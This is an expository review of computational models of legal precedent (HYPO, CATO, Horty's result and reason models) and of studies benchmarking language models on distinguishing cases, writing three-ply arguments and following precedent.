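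*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes HYPO, a program that compares cases by dimensions, meaning legally relevant respects in which a case can be better or worse for one side. HYPO has 13 dimensions for American trade-secret law. One is the number of people to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret. Another ranks the plaintiff's security measures on an eight-point scale, from minimal precautions to nondisclosure agreements with employees. Some dimensions have no range. For example, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to change jobs, but it doesn't help the defendant to have paid nobody.

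Given a new dispute, HYPO searches its 33 past cases and writes a three-ply argument, in which one side cites a case, the other responds and the first replies. Bench-Capon illustrates this with *USM Corp v. Marson Fastener Corp*, a Massachusetts dispute over the manufacture of blind rivets. USM, the plaintiff, cites *Space Aero v. Darling*, the closest case that a plaintiff won. The defendant distinguishes it by pointing out that USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders and the earlier plaintiff had not, then cites as counterexamples two equally close cases that a defendant won. The defendant could also distinguish *Space Aero* on a dimension the two cases share, for example if the secret had saved the earlier defendant much more time and money.

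In the rebuttal, USM can distinguish the counterexamples and stress any point on which its own case is stronger. It can also show that a weakness isn't fatal, for instance by citing a plaintiff who had told even more outsiders and still won.

HYPO treats one precedent as closer to a new case than another only if it shares every dimension that the other shares with the new case, and at least one more. *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with the rivet case and one of the counterexamples shares only two, but neither is closer, because at least one of the counterexample's two is not among *Space Aero*'s three. Comparing precedents this way, rather than by counting shared dimensions, avoids assuming that every dimension has the same weight, but it leaves many pairs of precedents unranked.

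The program's name comes from hypothetical cases. When a dispute falls between precedents that went different ways, a lawyer can move it along a dimension, or add or remove one, and ask where the outcome should change. For example, she might ask whether Mason would still have a secret if fifty bartenders had known the recipe. Perturbation tests apply the same idea to language models. Bench-Capon thinks the finished program used hypotheticals less than one might have hoped.

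He also explains why HYPO builds arguments from single precedents instead of fitting a statistical boundary between the cases plaintiffs won and those they lost. Lawyers don't reason that way, and 33 cases would be far too few to fit a boundary, since most involve only four or five of the 13 dimensions.

### CATO and its 26 factors

Ashley later moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where he and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO in the 1990s to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO replaces dimensions with factors. A factor is either present in a case or absent from it, and it always favours the same side. CATO has 26 factors, 13 favouring each side, numbered F1 to F27 with no F9. The descriptions below are shortened from *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025), which used CATO to test language models.

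| Favours the plaintiff | Favours the defendant |
|---|---|
| F2 Defendant paid plaintiff's employee to switch jobs | F1 Plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations with defendant |
| F4 Defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | F3 The employee being sued was the product's sole developer |
| F6 Plaintiff took security measures | F5 The agreement didn't specify what was confidential |
| F7 Former employee brought development information to defendant | F10 Plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders |
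| F8 The information saved defendant time or expense | F11 The information is about customers and suppliers |
| F12 Outsiders received it under confidentiality restrictions | F16 Others could learn it by reverse engineering |
| F13 The parties had a non-competition agreement | F17 Defendant developed the product by independent research |
| F14 Defendant used restricted materials | F19 Plaintiff took no security measures |
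| F15 Plaintiff was the only maker of the product | F20 Competitors knew the information |
| F18 Defendant's product was identical | F23 Plaintiff waived confidentiality in an agreement |
| F21 Defendant knew the information was confidential | F24 The information was available from public sources |
| F22 Defendant used invasive techniques | F25 Defendant reverse-engineered the information |
| F26 Defendant used deception | F27 Plaintiff disclosed it in a public forum |

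Small differences in wording matter here. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), which looks for signals of these factors inside language models, contrasts F16, whether anyone could reverse-engineer the information, with F25, whether the defendant did.

Factors are simpler than dimensions, but they lose information. Telling the secret to one outsider and telling it to a thousand both count as F10, and F6 covers every level of security above the lowest. Whoever describes the case must decide where a dimension stops helping the plaintiff, whereas in HYPO the two sides could argue about it.

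CATO also records why each factor matters, in a hierarchy that links factors to more general legal concerns and links those concerns to the issues in a claim. There are 11 concerns, such as whether the plaintiff made an effort to keep the information secret (C102). The five issues at the top are whether the information is a trade secret (I101), whether the defendant obtained it by improper means (I110), whether the defendant used it (I112), whether the parties had a confidential relationship (I114), and whether the defendant has rights in it (I124).

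A factor can count for or against a concern. A nondisclosure agreement (F4) is a reason to find an express duty of confidentiality (C121), and a waiver (F23) is a reason not to. When both are present, the waiver cancels the agreement. But if a defendant both deceived the plaintiff and reverse-engineered the product, Bench-Capon thinks there may be no general answer to whether the defendant used questionable means.

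If a client's case lacks a strength that the precedent had, a student can use the hierarchy to look for another factor that supports the same concern and argue that it makes up for the missing strength. In CATO, this is called downplaying the distinction. Her opponent emphasises the distinction by arguing that nothing in her case makes up for it. CATO only supplies such arguments and does not decide who wins.

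### When a distinction is significant

Zhang and colleagues turned these ideas into definitions that a program can apply. A case is a set of factors together with the side that won. Call the factors of the new case *N*, those of the precedent *P*, and the side that won the precedent *o*, and let *s(f)* be the side that factor *f* favours. Then *f* is a distinction in two situations:

- *f* ∈ *P*, *f* ∉ *N* and *s(f)* = *o*. The winner of the precedent had a strength that is missing from the new case.
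- *f* ∈ *N*, *f* ∉ *P* and *s(f)* ≠ *o*. The new case contains a strength for the other side that the precedent did not.

Any other difference makes the new case at least as good a candidate for the same result.

Each link in the hierarchy is strong or weak, and a path from a factor up to a concern is strong only if every link in it is strong. If a factor has only a weak path to a concern, and an opposing factor in the same case has a strong path to the same concern, the opposing factor blocks the first factor's support. Support is effective if it is strong, or if it is weak but not blocked.

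In the study's example, the plaintiff won a precedent case that involved security measures (F6) and a waiver of confidentiality (F23). F6 strongly supports the claim that she tried to keep the information secret, and F23 weakly opposes it, so F6 blocks F23. The new plaintiff took no security measures (F19). Her opponent can argue that the precedent contained nothing comparable on the defendant's side, because the waiver no longer counts.

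When a distinction *D* supports a concern, a lawyer can emphasise *D* on that concern if the other case has no effective support for the concern from the side *D* favours. The lawyer can downplay *D* on that concern if the other case does have such support, from a different factor. *D* is a significant distinction if a lawyer can emphasise it on at least one concern and cannot downplay it on any. Issues count as concerns here.

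It follows that for any single concern, a distinction can be either emphasised or downplayed, but not both. Both moves can be available for the same distinction only because a factor usually supports several concerns. If a distinction cannot be downplayed on any of its concerns, it can be emphasised on all of them, so the definition's requirement that it can be emphasised adds nothing. The test is therefore whether the other case has effective support for any concern that the distinction supports. If it does, even for one concern at the top of the hierarchy, the distinction is not significant.

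### A worked case

In a simplified version of Mason's case, the plaintiff took security measures (F6), disclosed the information in negotiations with the defendant (F1), and made a product that competitors could reverse-engineer (F16). She cites a precedent won by a plaintiff with F6, F1 and a nondisclosure agreement (F4). The precedent's factors are *P* = {F4, F6, F1}, the new case's are *N* = {F6, F1, F16}, and the winning side *o* is the plaintiff.

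F6 and F1 are in both cases, so neither is a distinction, although F1 hurts the plaintiff. F4 is a distinction because it helped the winner of the precedent and is missing from the current case. F16 is a distinction because it helps the defendant in the current case and was missing from the precedent.

The test of F4 starts with the concern about an express confidentiality agreement (C121). The new case has only one factor in the plaintiff's favour, F6, and locking up a recipe doesn't show that anyone promised to keep it secret. The defendant can therefore emphasise F4 by arguing that the earlier defendant promised secrecy and he did not.

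But F4 also supports a different concern, the plaintiff's general effort to maintain secrecy (C102), because an agreement with the defendant is one way of keeping the information from him (C122). F6 has a strong path to C102, so nothing in the new case can block it. The plaintiff can reply that the agreement mattered because it showed that the information's owner guarded it, and that her security measures show the same. This one reply is enough to keep F4 from being a significant distinction. The computation doesn't show whether its answer is good law, and a judge might still care that the defendant never promised anything.

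Whether F16 is significant depends on the strength of a link. The precedent contains nothing for the defendant on whether the information is available elsewhere (C108), so the current defendant can emphasise F16. But F16 and F1 both count against the information being a trade secret at all (I101). If F1 has a strong path to that issue, the earlier defendant also had effective support on it, and the plaintiff can downplay F16 because the earlier plaintiff won despite a weakness on the same issue. If F1's path is weak and F6's is strong, F6 blocks F1 and F16 becomes significant. A model that misreads one dotted line in the diagram will therefore misjudge F16.

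### Three tasks for language models

Zhang and colleagues gave models three tasks of 253 items each. The models had to list all the distinctions between two cases, judge a single distinction, and, in the hardest task, find all the significant distinctions. A program generated pairs of cases with four factors each and tailored them to the task, for instance by including blocked support. A symbolic solver, a program that applies the definitions mechanically, computed the right answers.

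The prompts contained the definitions, a step-by-step procedure and a solved example. Where the task needed the hierarchy, the prompt also gave it as a text diagram. The models therefore didn't need to know any law or work out the factors from a story. The models all date from May to August 2025. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Model | List distinctions | Judge one distinction | Find all significant ones | Predicted for "find all" |
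|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% | 54% |
| Qwen3 235B, with written working | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B, without | 100% | 30.04% | 0% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the results on the hardest task as a collapse and take them as a sign of fundamental limits in how the models reason. They also suspect that ordinary legal work may hide the same weakness, because a model can adapt solutions from its training data. This is possible, but training data also contains far more prose about cases than diagrams of factor hierarchies, so models might do better on ordinary cases for reasons other than recall.

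### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Some of the collapse comes from the scoring. An answer to "find all" counts as correct only if it matches the solver's set exactly, so one misjudged distinction makes the whole answer wrong. Because the chances multiply, 79% accuracy on each of four distinctions gives about a 38% chance of a correct answer, and 92% gives about 72%. Harvey's all-criteria rule has the same effect on scores for legal memos.

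This prediction assumes that items have four distinctions on average, that errors are independent, and that the distinctions in the two tasks are equally hard. The one item that the study works through has four distinctions, but the average may differ. If the generator had drawn factors purely at random, the average would be about 3.4, which would raise the predictions a little.

Arithmetic explains nearly all of Qwen3's result with written working. It scored 34% against a prediction of 38%, and the margin of error with 253 items is about six points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b did somewhat worse than predicted.

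GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse, and no plausible number of distinctions would explain it. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions between them. Even with eight in every item, a model that judges 92% of them correctly would get 52% of the items right, but GPT-5 got 23%. The predicted score would fall that low only with about 18 distinctions per item. Clustering of errors in difficult items would not explain the low scores either, because it would leave more of the other items free of errors and so raise the predicted score.

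Something else must have made the hardest task harder for these two models. Its distinctions may have been more difficult, since the team tailored the cases to each task separately. Or the models may judge a distinction less carefully when they have to find and judge several in one answer, which would support the study's interpretation.

The scores for judging one distinction may also be flawed. The study defines a correct answer as two correct yes-or-no values, one for emphasising and one for downplaying, but the published prompt asks only whether the distinction is significant. If only that answer was scored, a coin toss would get 50% on average, and Qwen3's 30% without written working would be worse than chance. If most of the correct answers were also the same, a model could score well by favouring that answer.

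GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, 77% and 86% on single distinctions, but got nearly the same number of the 253 hardest items right (59, 57 and 55), which is a little suspicious. One explanation is that all three misjudged a particular kind of distinction. Knowing how many distinctions each model misjudged per item would help to settle this, but the study scores only exact matches.

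The paper's one detailed example of an error fits the idea that the search for alternative support is the hard part. The defendant had won the precedent, and one of the four distinctions was that the new defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's (F18). The model, gpt-oss-120b, searched the precedent for something that supported the same concerns, found nothing, and called F18 significant. It missed the earlier defendant's use of invasive techniques (F22), which, like F18, supports a finding of improper means. Qwen3's much longer analysis of the same item correctly identified a substitute in the new case for another of the distinctions, disclosure in a public forum.

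No published study appears to have rerun these tasks on models from 2026. A rerun would take little work, because the solver marks the answers and the generator can make new items. The existing scores are for models from mid-2025, and newer ones may do much better.

### Whether longer thinking hurts

Models used more tokens, the chunks of text they produce, on wrong answers than on right ones, a finding that gives the study its title. GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens of written working on the single distinctions it misjudged and 3,081 on those it got right. Zhang and colleagues say the pattern is consistent across models and suggest that models get stuck in unproductive loops.

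Their own figures are more mixed. GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 clearly used more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash used almost the same number on both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer on its wrong answers in both of the harder tasks. Where the pattern does hold, the simplest explanation is that difficult items take longer and more often go wrong. Human exam candidates also spend longer on the questions they fail, but that doesn't mean they would do better by thinking less.

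Qwen3 is better evidence because the team tested it with and without written working. With written working, its accuracy on single distinctions rose from 30% to 79%, and the share of the 253 items in which it found every significant distinction rose from zero to 34%. This version also wrote more than any other model on every task and did best on the hardest one. Models evidently need to write out their steps to trace a hierarchy, though longer answers are not always better.

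### Three-ply arguments

Lawyers also have to use distinctions in their arguments. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could write HYPO's three-ply arguments from lists of CATO factors. Three of them, Li Zhang, Morgan Gray and Kevin Ashley, also worked on the three-task study. People had graded such arguments in an earlier pilot, and this study aimed to automate the grading.

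Each item had a new case, a precedent that the plaintiff won and a precedent that the defendant won, with about 12 factors each. The model being tested wrote the plaintiff's argument, the defendant's response and the plaintiff's rebuttal. GPT-4.1 then listed the factors that the model had attributed to each case, and a program compared these lists with the real ones. The team tested eight models in May 2025, using 30 items for each version of the test.

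The invention score is 1 − *N<sub>H</sub>*/*N<sub>GT</sub>*, where *N<sub>H</sub>* is the number of factors the argument places in a case that doesn't have them, and *N<sub>GT</sub>* is the number of factors in the three cases. All the models scored above 90% when there was something to argue about. But this score makes models that write little look more accurate than they are. GPT-4o-mini scored 97% while mentioning only 42% of the available factors, so roughly 7% of the factors it mentioned were invented. The table shows the invented share of each model's mentioned factors, calculated from the published averages, next to the share of real factors the model used. The last column is for a version of the test in which the model should have refused to argue.

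| Model | Real factors used | Invented, as share of mentions | Refused when it should (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 0.4% | 26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 4% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 73% | 11% | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 69% | 5% | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 11% | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 61% | 12% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54% | 5% | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 7% | 0 |

Most of the invented factors probably came from mixing up the cases. In the team's example, GPT-4o, the most accurate model, wrote that the defendant knew the information was confidential (F21) in both the new case and the plaintiff's precedent, but F21 was absent from the precedent. In a real brief, this would be a false statement about a cited case that opposing counsel would find.

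Leaving factors out is less clearly a fault. Llama 3 8B failed to mention that an employee had brought product information to the defendant in both the new case and the plaintiff's precedent. That omission matters because the shared factor helped the plaintiff. But a good advocate doesn't recite every fact, and the measure counts every factor. The prompt's worked example takes about 180 words to cover 17 factors, and the test items had about twice as many factors. Most models had a limit of 500 tokens, which may have forced some omissions, although Zhang, Gray and colleagues considered it sufficient.

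Another version of the test swapped the two precedents in the prompt, so the model had to work out from the outcomes which one each side should cite. The models invented factors about as often as before, but seven of the eight used fewer of the real ones. GPT-4o's use of the real factors fell from 85% to 77%.

Neither measure checks whether a factor appears on the right side of the argument. In the same GPT-4o answer, the plaintiff lists two factors that favour the defendant, a waiver of confidentiality and the defendant's reverse engineering, among the features her case shares with the precedent. She could mention them to show that the earlier plaintiff won despite them, but presenting them as strengths would weaken her case. The score would be the same either way.

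### Cases with nothing in common

The test of refusal used cases that shared no factors with either precedent. In CATO, a side may cite a precedent only if it won that case and the two cases share at least one factor in its favour, according to *Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*. The test cases therefore had no analogy to draw. The prompt included an instruction, marked important, to say that there was no common factor and stop.

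Most of the models usually produced the requested argument even when the precedents didn't support it. Three of the eight never refused, Llama 3 70B refused once in 30 items, and only GPT-4o refused reliably.

However, what they wrote was often true. In one of its four failures, GPT-4o correctly argued that the defendant had used invasive techniques and deception, which helped the plaintiff's case, but this was not an argument from precedent.

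The rule also excludes some strong arguments. In the study's example, the new plaintiff took security measures and the defendant used invasive techniques, and nothing favours the defendant. In the precedent, the plaintiff won although she had disclosed the information both in negotiations and in public, and nothing favoured her. The two cases share no factor, so the expected answer is to refuse. But by the definition in the three-task study there is no distinction between them, since the earlier plaintiff had no strength that the new one lacks, and the new defendant has no strengths. The new plaintiff can therefore argue a fortiori that she should win, because the earlier plaintiff won even though every factor present was against her.

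A real court is unlikely to have produced such a precedent, and a model that argued from it would still have disobeyed a clear instruction. The test is therefore a better measure of following instructions than of identifying useless precedents.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill made a worse mistake on one item. It wrote that it should check for common factors and stop if there were none. It then wrote that the new case and the precedent both had security measures and a defendant who knew the information was confidential, though the cases shared no factors.

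## Tests of whether a precedent binds

CATO leaves the decision to the reader, but sometimes a court can reach only one outcome without contradicting an earlier decision. The main account of this precedential constraint goes back to the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, who suggested in 2005 that a precedent records how a court weighed the reasons on each side, and that later courts must respect that weighing. The philosopher John Horty turned the idea into a formal theory in 2011, restated it in terms of factors with Bench-Capon in 2012, and developed it at length in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025).

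Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give an example. A bylaw bars vehicles from a park, and a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is motorised and fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A motorised scooter that is just as dangerous must also count as a vehicle. An ambulance involves a consideration that the first court did not weigh, so the next court may decide either way.

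### The result model and the reason model

Horty gives two definitions of when a precedent binds. In both, *W* is the set of factors that favoured the winner of the precedent and *L* is the set that favoured the loser. In the new case, *A* is the set of factors that favour the side that won the precedent and *B* is the set that favour the other side.

Under the result model, the side that won the precedent must also win the new case if *W* ⊆ *A* and *B* ⊆ *L*, meaning that it has every strength it had in the precedent and no new weakness. This condition formalizes the a fortiori argument, and it holds exactly when the new case contains no distinction in CATO's sense.

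The reason model also uses the court's reason, a set *R* of the winner's factors that the court thought enough to outweigh *L*, the set of all the loser's factors. The decision therefore ranks *R* above *L*. Adding more of the winner's factors to *R* can only strengthen it, and removing factors from *L* can only weaken it, so the decision also ranks any set *X* above any set *Y* if *R* ⊆ *X* and *Y* ⊆ *L*. Two decisions are inconsistent if one ranks *X* above *Y* and the other ranks *Y* above *X*. A side must win a new case if a decision for its opponent would be inconsistent with an earlier one, whatever reason the new court gave.

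In *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken proves a shortcut that avoids the labor of checking every possible reason. If the past decisions are consistent with one another, a side must win exactly when it won some precedent for which *R* ⊆ *A* and *B* ⊆ *L*. This test differs from the result model's only in using *R* instead of *W*, so the two models agree whenever the court relied on all of the winner's factors.

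### One precedent and three new cases

Suppose a plaintiff won a trade-secret case because she took security measures (F6). The defendant had also signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4), but she had disclosed the information in negotiations with him (F1), which weakened her case. The factors favoring the winner are then *W* = {F4, F6}, the factors favoring the loser are *L* = {F1}, and the reason for the decision is *R* = {F6}. The three new cases below show what this precedent requires.

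| For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|
| F4, F6, F21 | F1 | Plaintiff must win | Plaintiff must win |
| F6 | F1 | Open | Plaintiff must win |
| F4, F6 | F1, F16 | Open | Open |

In the first case the defendant also knew that the information was confidential (F21), which makes the plaintiff's position stronger than in the precedent.

In the second case, nobody signed an agreement. Under the result model, this distinguishes the case from the precedent and leaves the court free to decide either way. Under the reason model, the missing agreement doesn't matter because the first court did not rely on it. If the new court found for the defendant, its only possible reason would be F1, which would rank F1 above F6, the reverse of the precedent's ranking.

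In the third case, competitors could reverse-engineer the product (F16), a weakness the first court never considered. The court may find for either side, but the precedent still limits the reasons it can give. If it finds for the defendant because of F16, it does not contradict the precedent. If it finds for the defendant because of F1 alone, it ranks F1 above F4 and F6 together, and therefore above F6 alone, which the precedent rules out. A language model could therefore give a permissible answer for an impermissible reason, and a program could detect this.

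A single precedent settles very few of the possible combinations of factors. CATO's 26 factors allow 2<sup>26</sup> combinations, or about 67 million, and this precedent settles 4,096 of them under the result model and 8,192 under the reason model.

### Disputed reasons and conflicting precedents

The reason model gives precedents more force, but someone has to specify the court's reason. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) describes how courts that want to escape a precedent sometimes reinterpret it to depend on facts the earlier court did not mention in its reasons. In the second case above, the defendant could argue that the first court took the nondisclosure agreement for granted. If the new court agrees, *R* becomes {F4, F6} and the precedent no longer binds it. A tester who uses the reason model should therefore state the reason in the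 prompt, or use only cases on which both models agree.

Real precedents also conflict. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, describe a plaintiff who had taken security measures and won, although she had disclosed information to outsiders and the product could be reverse-engineered. Another plaintiff had a stronger case but lost. She had also taken security measures, the defendant had deceived her, and the only factor against her was that the product could be reverse-engineered. A third plaintiff with all four factors must win under the first decision and lose under the second.

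Lawyers would then ask which court made each decision, and when. In Di Florio and colleagues' simplified account of England and Wales, County Court decisions bind nobody, so a conflicting decision by the Court of Appeal prevails. If the UK Supreme Court made both decisions, the later one overrules the earlier, since that court may depart from its own past rulings. A test with conflicting precedents would have to give the court and date of each decision.

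The models also cover dimensions, which are factors that vary by degree. If a plaintiff who told ten outsiders the secret won, one who told three must also win if everything else is the same, but one who told fifty need not. Bench-Capon and colleagues note that some points on a dimension, such as moderate security measures, may favour neither side. Prakken's version avoids this problem by requiring only that people agree which direction of change helps which side.

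### Tests that need no answer key

The models suggest two tests that a tester can run even on cases whose correct outcome is disputed.

The first is a monotonicity test. The tester asks a language model to decide a case, then adds a fact that favours the winning side, or removes one that favours the losing side, and asks again. The outcome must not reverse. If the model finds for the plaintiff on F6, F1 and F16, it must also find for her when the tester adds that the defendant knew the information was confidential.

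The test works even when experts disagree about who should win the original case. If the model finds for the plaintiff in the weaker case but for the defendant in the stronger one, it has contradicted a precedent it set itself, and at least one of the two answers is wrong. The tester needs experts to agree only on which side the added fact favours, which is much easier than getting them to agree on the result or on an essay mark.

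In the second test, the tester treats each of a language model's decisions as a precedent for the rest and looks for contradictions. Because an inconsistency always involves two decisions, a program can check every pair, or 4,950 pairs for 100 cases. Most randomly chosen pairs are not comparable, so the tester should generate cases that differ by only a few factors. If the language model also states its reasons, the tester can apply the stricter reason model. A language model that finds for the first plaintiff because of F6, and then for the defendant in the case with only F6 and F1, has contradicted its own reason.

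Neither test is enough to show legal reasoning. A model that always finds for the plaintiff never contradicts itself, so a tester also needs some cases where the supplied precedents require a decision for the plaintiff and others where they require one for the defendant. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so it is safer to ask each question many times and check that the plaintiff's share of wins doesn't fall when her case improves.

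Removing a fact is riskier than adding one. If a story no longer mentions security measures, a reader may conclude that there were none, and CATO counts the absence of security measures as a separate factor for the defendant (F19). Prakken discusses whether a missing factor should count for the other side, and Horty suggests deciding this separately for each factor. A tester can avoid the issue by stating which facts are unknown.

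### Applying the theory to data and classifiers

Researchers have used this theory to study other kinds of AI. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort cases into categories, such as "likely to reoffend" and "unlikely to reoffend". In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi, Prakken and Verheij (2024) treat the examples as precedents and the labels as their outcomes. They can then check whether the training data force a particular answer in a new case, and whether the classifier gives it. An example that forces the answer can also serve as an explanation, since people are used to explanations that cite a similar case with the same outcome. Van Woerkom's 2025 doctoral thesis, also titled *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, implements the theory in software, tests it on several datasets and includes a case study of COMPAS, a controversial American tool that predicts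 reoffending.

If the labels record decisions, such as who got bail, an inconsistency suggests that somebody treated like cases differently. There may be nothing wrong when the labels record events, such as who reoffended, because a person with two past convictions can reoffend while one with five does not. A classifier that predicts such events may still need to be consistent if courts use its output to make decisions.

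### The closest test of a language model

One experiment in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) comes closest to an a fortiori test of a language model. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 real suspects from the COMPAS data. They also made ten altered versions of each suspect with a better or worse criminal record, by switching the arrest between a misdemeanour and a felony or by changing the number of past crimes. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record.

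The 5% is hard to interpret as an error rate. Suspects originally granted bail could not show this error, so the rate among those denied bail must be higher. But each suspect had several altered versions, so the rate per comparison may be much lower. The researchers thought the model did fairly well because the descriptions contained only a few features, so it could apply a simple rule. Full case narratives would probably be harder.

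In a second experiment, on an older type of language model that predicted human-rights violations, rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact to which the model gave most weight reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. Random additions to a case may likewise miss most of the contradictions that a targeted search would find.

The bail experiment supplied no precedents. No published study appears to have given a language model a set of precedents and checked whether it recognises when they force an outcome, although the test exists and would take little work to run. The program that generated CATO cases for Zhang and colleagues could produce the items, and a short program could mark them using Prakken's shortcut. The model would choose between "the plaintiff must win", "the defendant must win" and "open". The three cases above show why all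 three answers are needed. A model that follows any similar precedent would get the third case wrong, while one that requires an exact match would get the first wrong. The second case would test whether the model took the court's stated reason into account.

### Precedents and sympathetic defendants

Other experiments have varied the precedents given to a model. *Judge AI* used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment first run on 31 American federal judges. The case was an appeal by a general who had helped an army that committed war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Half the time the materials included a real precedent that did not require this proof, which favored affirming his conviction, and half the time one that did, which favored reversing it. The materials also described the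 general as either a remorseful peacemaker or a man who mocked the tribunal.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often it, the judges and a group of law students affirmed the conviction. Most of the figures are approximate because they were calculated from the published differences between the groups.

| | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent points to affirming | 98% | 92% | 65% |
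| Precedent points to reversing | 76% | 60% | 86% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 77% | 56% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 77% | 93% |

GPT-4o was more likely to affirm when the precedent supported affirming, and the defendant's character made no significant difference to its decisions. The defendant's character did influence the judges. They also affirmed more often when the precedent was against affirming, but that is probably an accident of the small sample.

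However, GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than the study's summary suggests. It affirmed about three times in four even when the precedent pointed towards reversal. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the precedent was persuasive, not binding, and a judge could think that the evidence met the stricter requirement anyway. GPT-4o also read its own summary of the precedent because the full text was too long. The experiment shows that the precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions and that an arguably irrelevant fact did not. But it doesn't test a fortiori reasoning, because it didn't make the general's case stronger or weaker in a legally relevant way.

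In the follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case with a clearer answer, a car accident that 61 federal judges had ruled on in an earlier experiment. The choice was between the law of Kansas, which capped part of the damages at $250,000, and that of Nebraska, which had no cap and would give the victim $750,000. A judge in Wyoming had to use the law of the state where the accident happened. A judge in South Dakota had to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it 52% of the time. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31% of their decisions when the law required it in 46%.

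In a perturbation test, GPT-5 changed its answer when a legally relevant fact changed and kept it when only the parties' likeability changed. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time. However, the task was closer to applying a rule than to comparing cases, and Posner and Saran themselves doubt that the South Dakota standard always points to the parties' home state. The results show that recent models can follow authority in the prompt when it gives a clear instruction, but not whether they can identify when a new case is stronger than a precedent.

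### Past cases with and without decisions

A November 2026 study comes closer, although it concerns refunds and warranty claims. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 65 requests, made under the policies of nine companies and agencies, that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. In one, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The researchers showed the model each request with three past cases that were near-copies of it, with facts that clearly called for either approval (no hot water at all) or denial (a shower head that sprays slightly to one side). Each past case came with a recorded decision to approve, one to deny, or none, and the recorded decision could contradict the facts.

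The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request. Without any past cases, it approved 51.5% of the time.

| Facts of the past cases | Recorded as approved | No decision recorded | Recorded as denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for approval | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Call for denial | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

Two of these combinations come close to testing a fortiori reasoning, though Yao and colleagues did not set out to test it. If the company refunded a guest for a crooked shower head, the guest with ten minutes of hot water has a stronger claim and should get a refund. If it refused a refund to a guest who had no hot water, the guest with ten minutes should get nothing. DeepSeek's approval rate was highest for the first combination, at 76.7%, and lowest for the second, at 6.4%.

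A simpler possible explanation is that DeepSeek copies recorded decisions and, separately, judges a request more harshly when it appears next to stronger ones. The middle column shows the second effect alone, and the two together would produce the same pattern. Many of the past cases also differed from the request on a different rule, so they were not strictly stronger or weaker. A second set of past cases changed only the facts relevant to the disputed rule, so it suits an a fortiori test better, but the published results for that set combine the cases that would force an answer with those that would not.

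Past cases with no recorded decision cannot bind under either of Horty's models, so they should not change the outcome. But all six Claude and GPT models tested approved less often when shown undecided cases whose facts called for approval than when shown ones whose facts called for denial. The gap was 13 to 41 points, depending on the model and the set of past cases. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with a panel of human annotators 94.9% of the time when it saw no past cases, and less often whenever it saw undecided ones.

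Yao and colleagues offer two explanations that their data cannot separate. The models may use the stronger cases to identify something the request lacks, even if the policy does not require it, or strong cases may raise the standard. A lawyer can make the first mistake too, by treating a precedent's strongest fact as a requirement. Under the result model, a plaintiff's win with overwhelming evidence does not establish whether weaker evidence is enough.

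Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol did not follow the recorded decisions. The prompt told the models to apply the written policy, so this was not a failure to respect precedent. The requests were also close calls, particularly for DeepSeek, and a refund policy is not case law. The study still gives reason for caution when supplying a model with past cases as background. Testers should include a condition without the decisions.

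### Altered authorities

A precedent binds only if it is real and still in force. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* tests what models do when an authority in the prompt is wrong. Its 1,127 multiple-choice questions cover how one European Union law affects another, for instance whether a regulation repeals an earlier one or extends its validity. Models answered from memory, then with the correct documents, and then with versions in which another model had changed dates, exceptions or the relationship between the laws. The instructions allowed the models answering the questions to disregard text that seemed misleading.

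| Model | From memory | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
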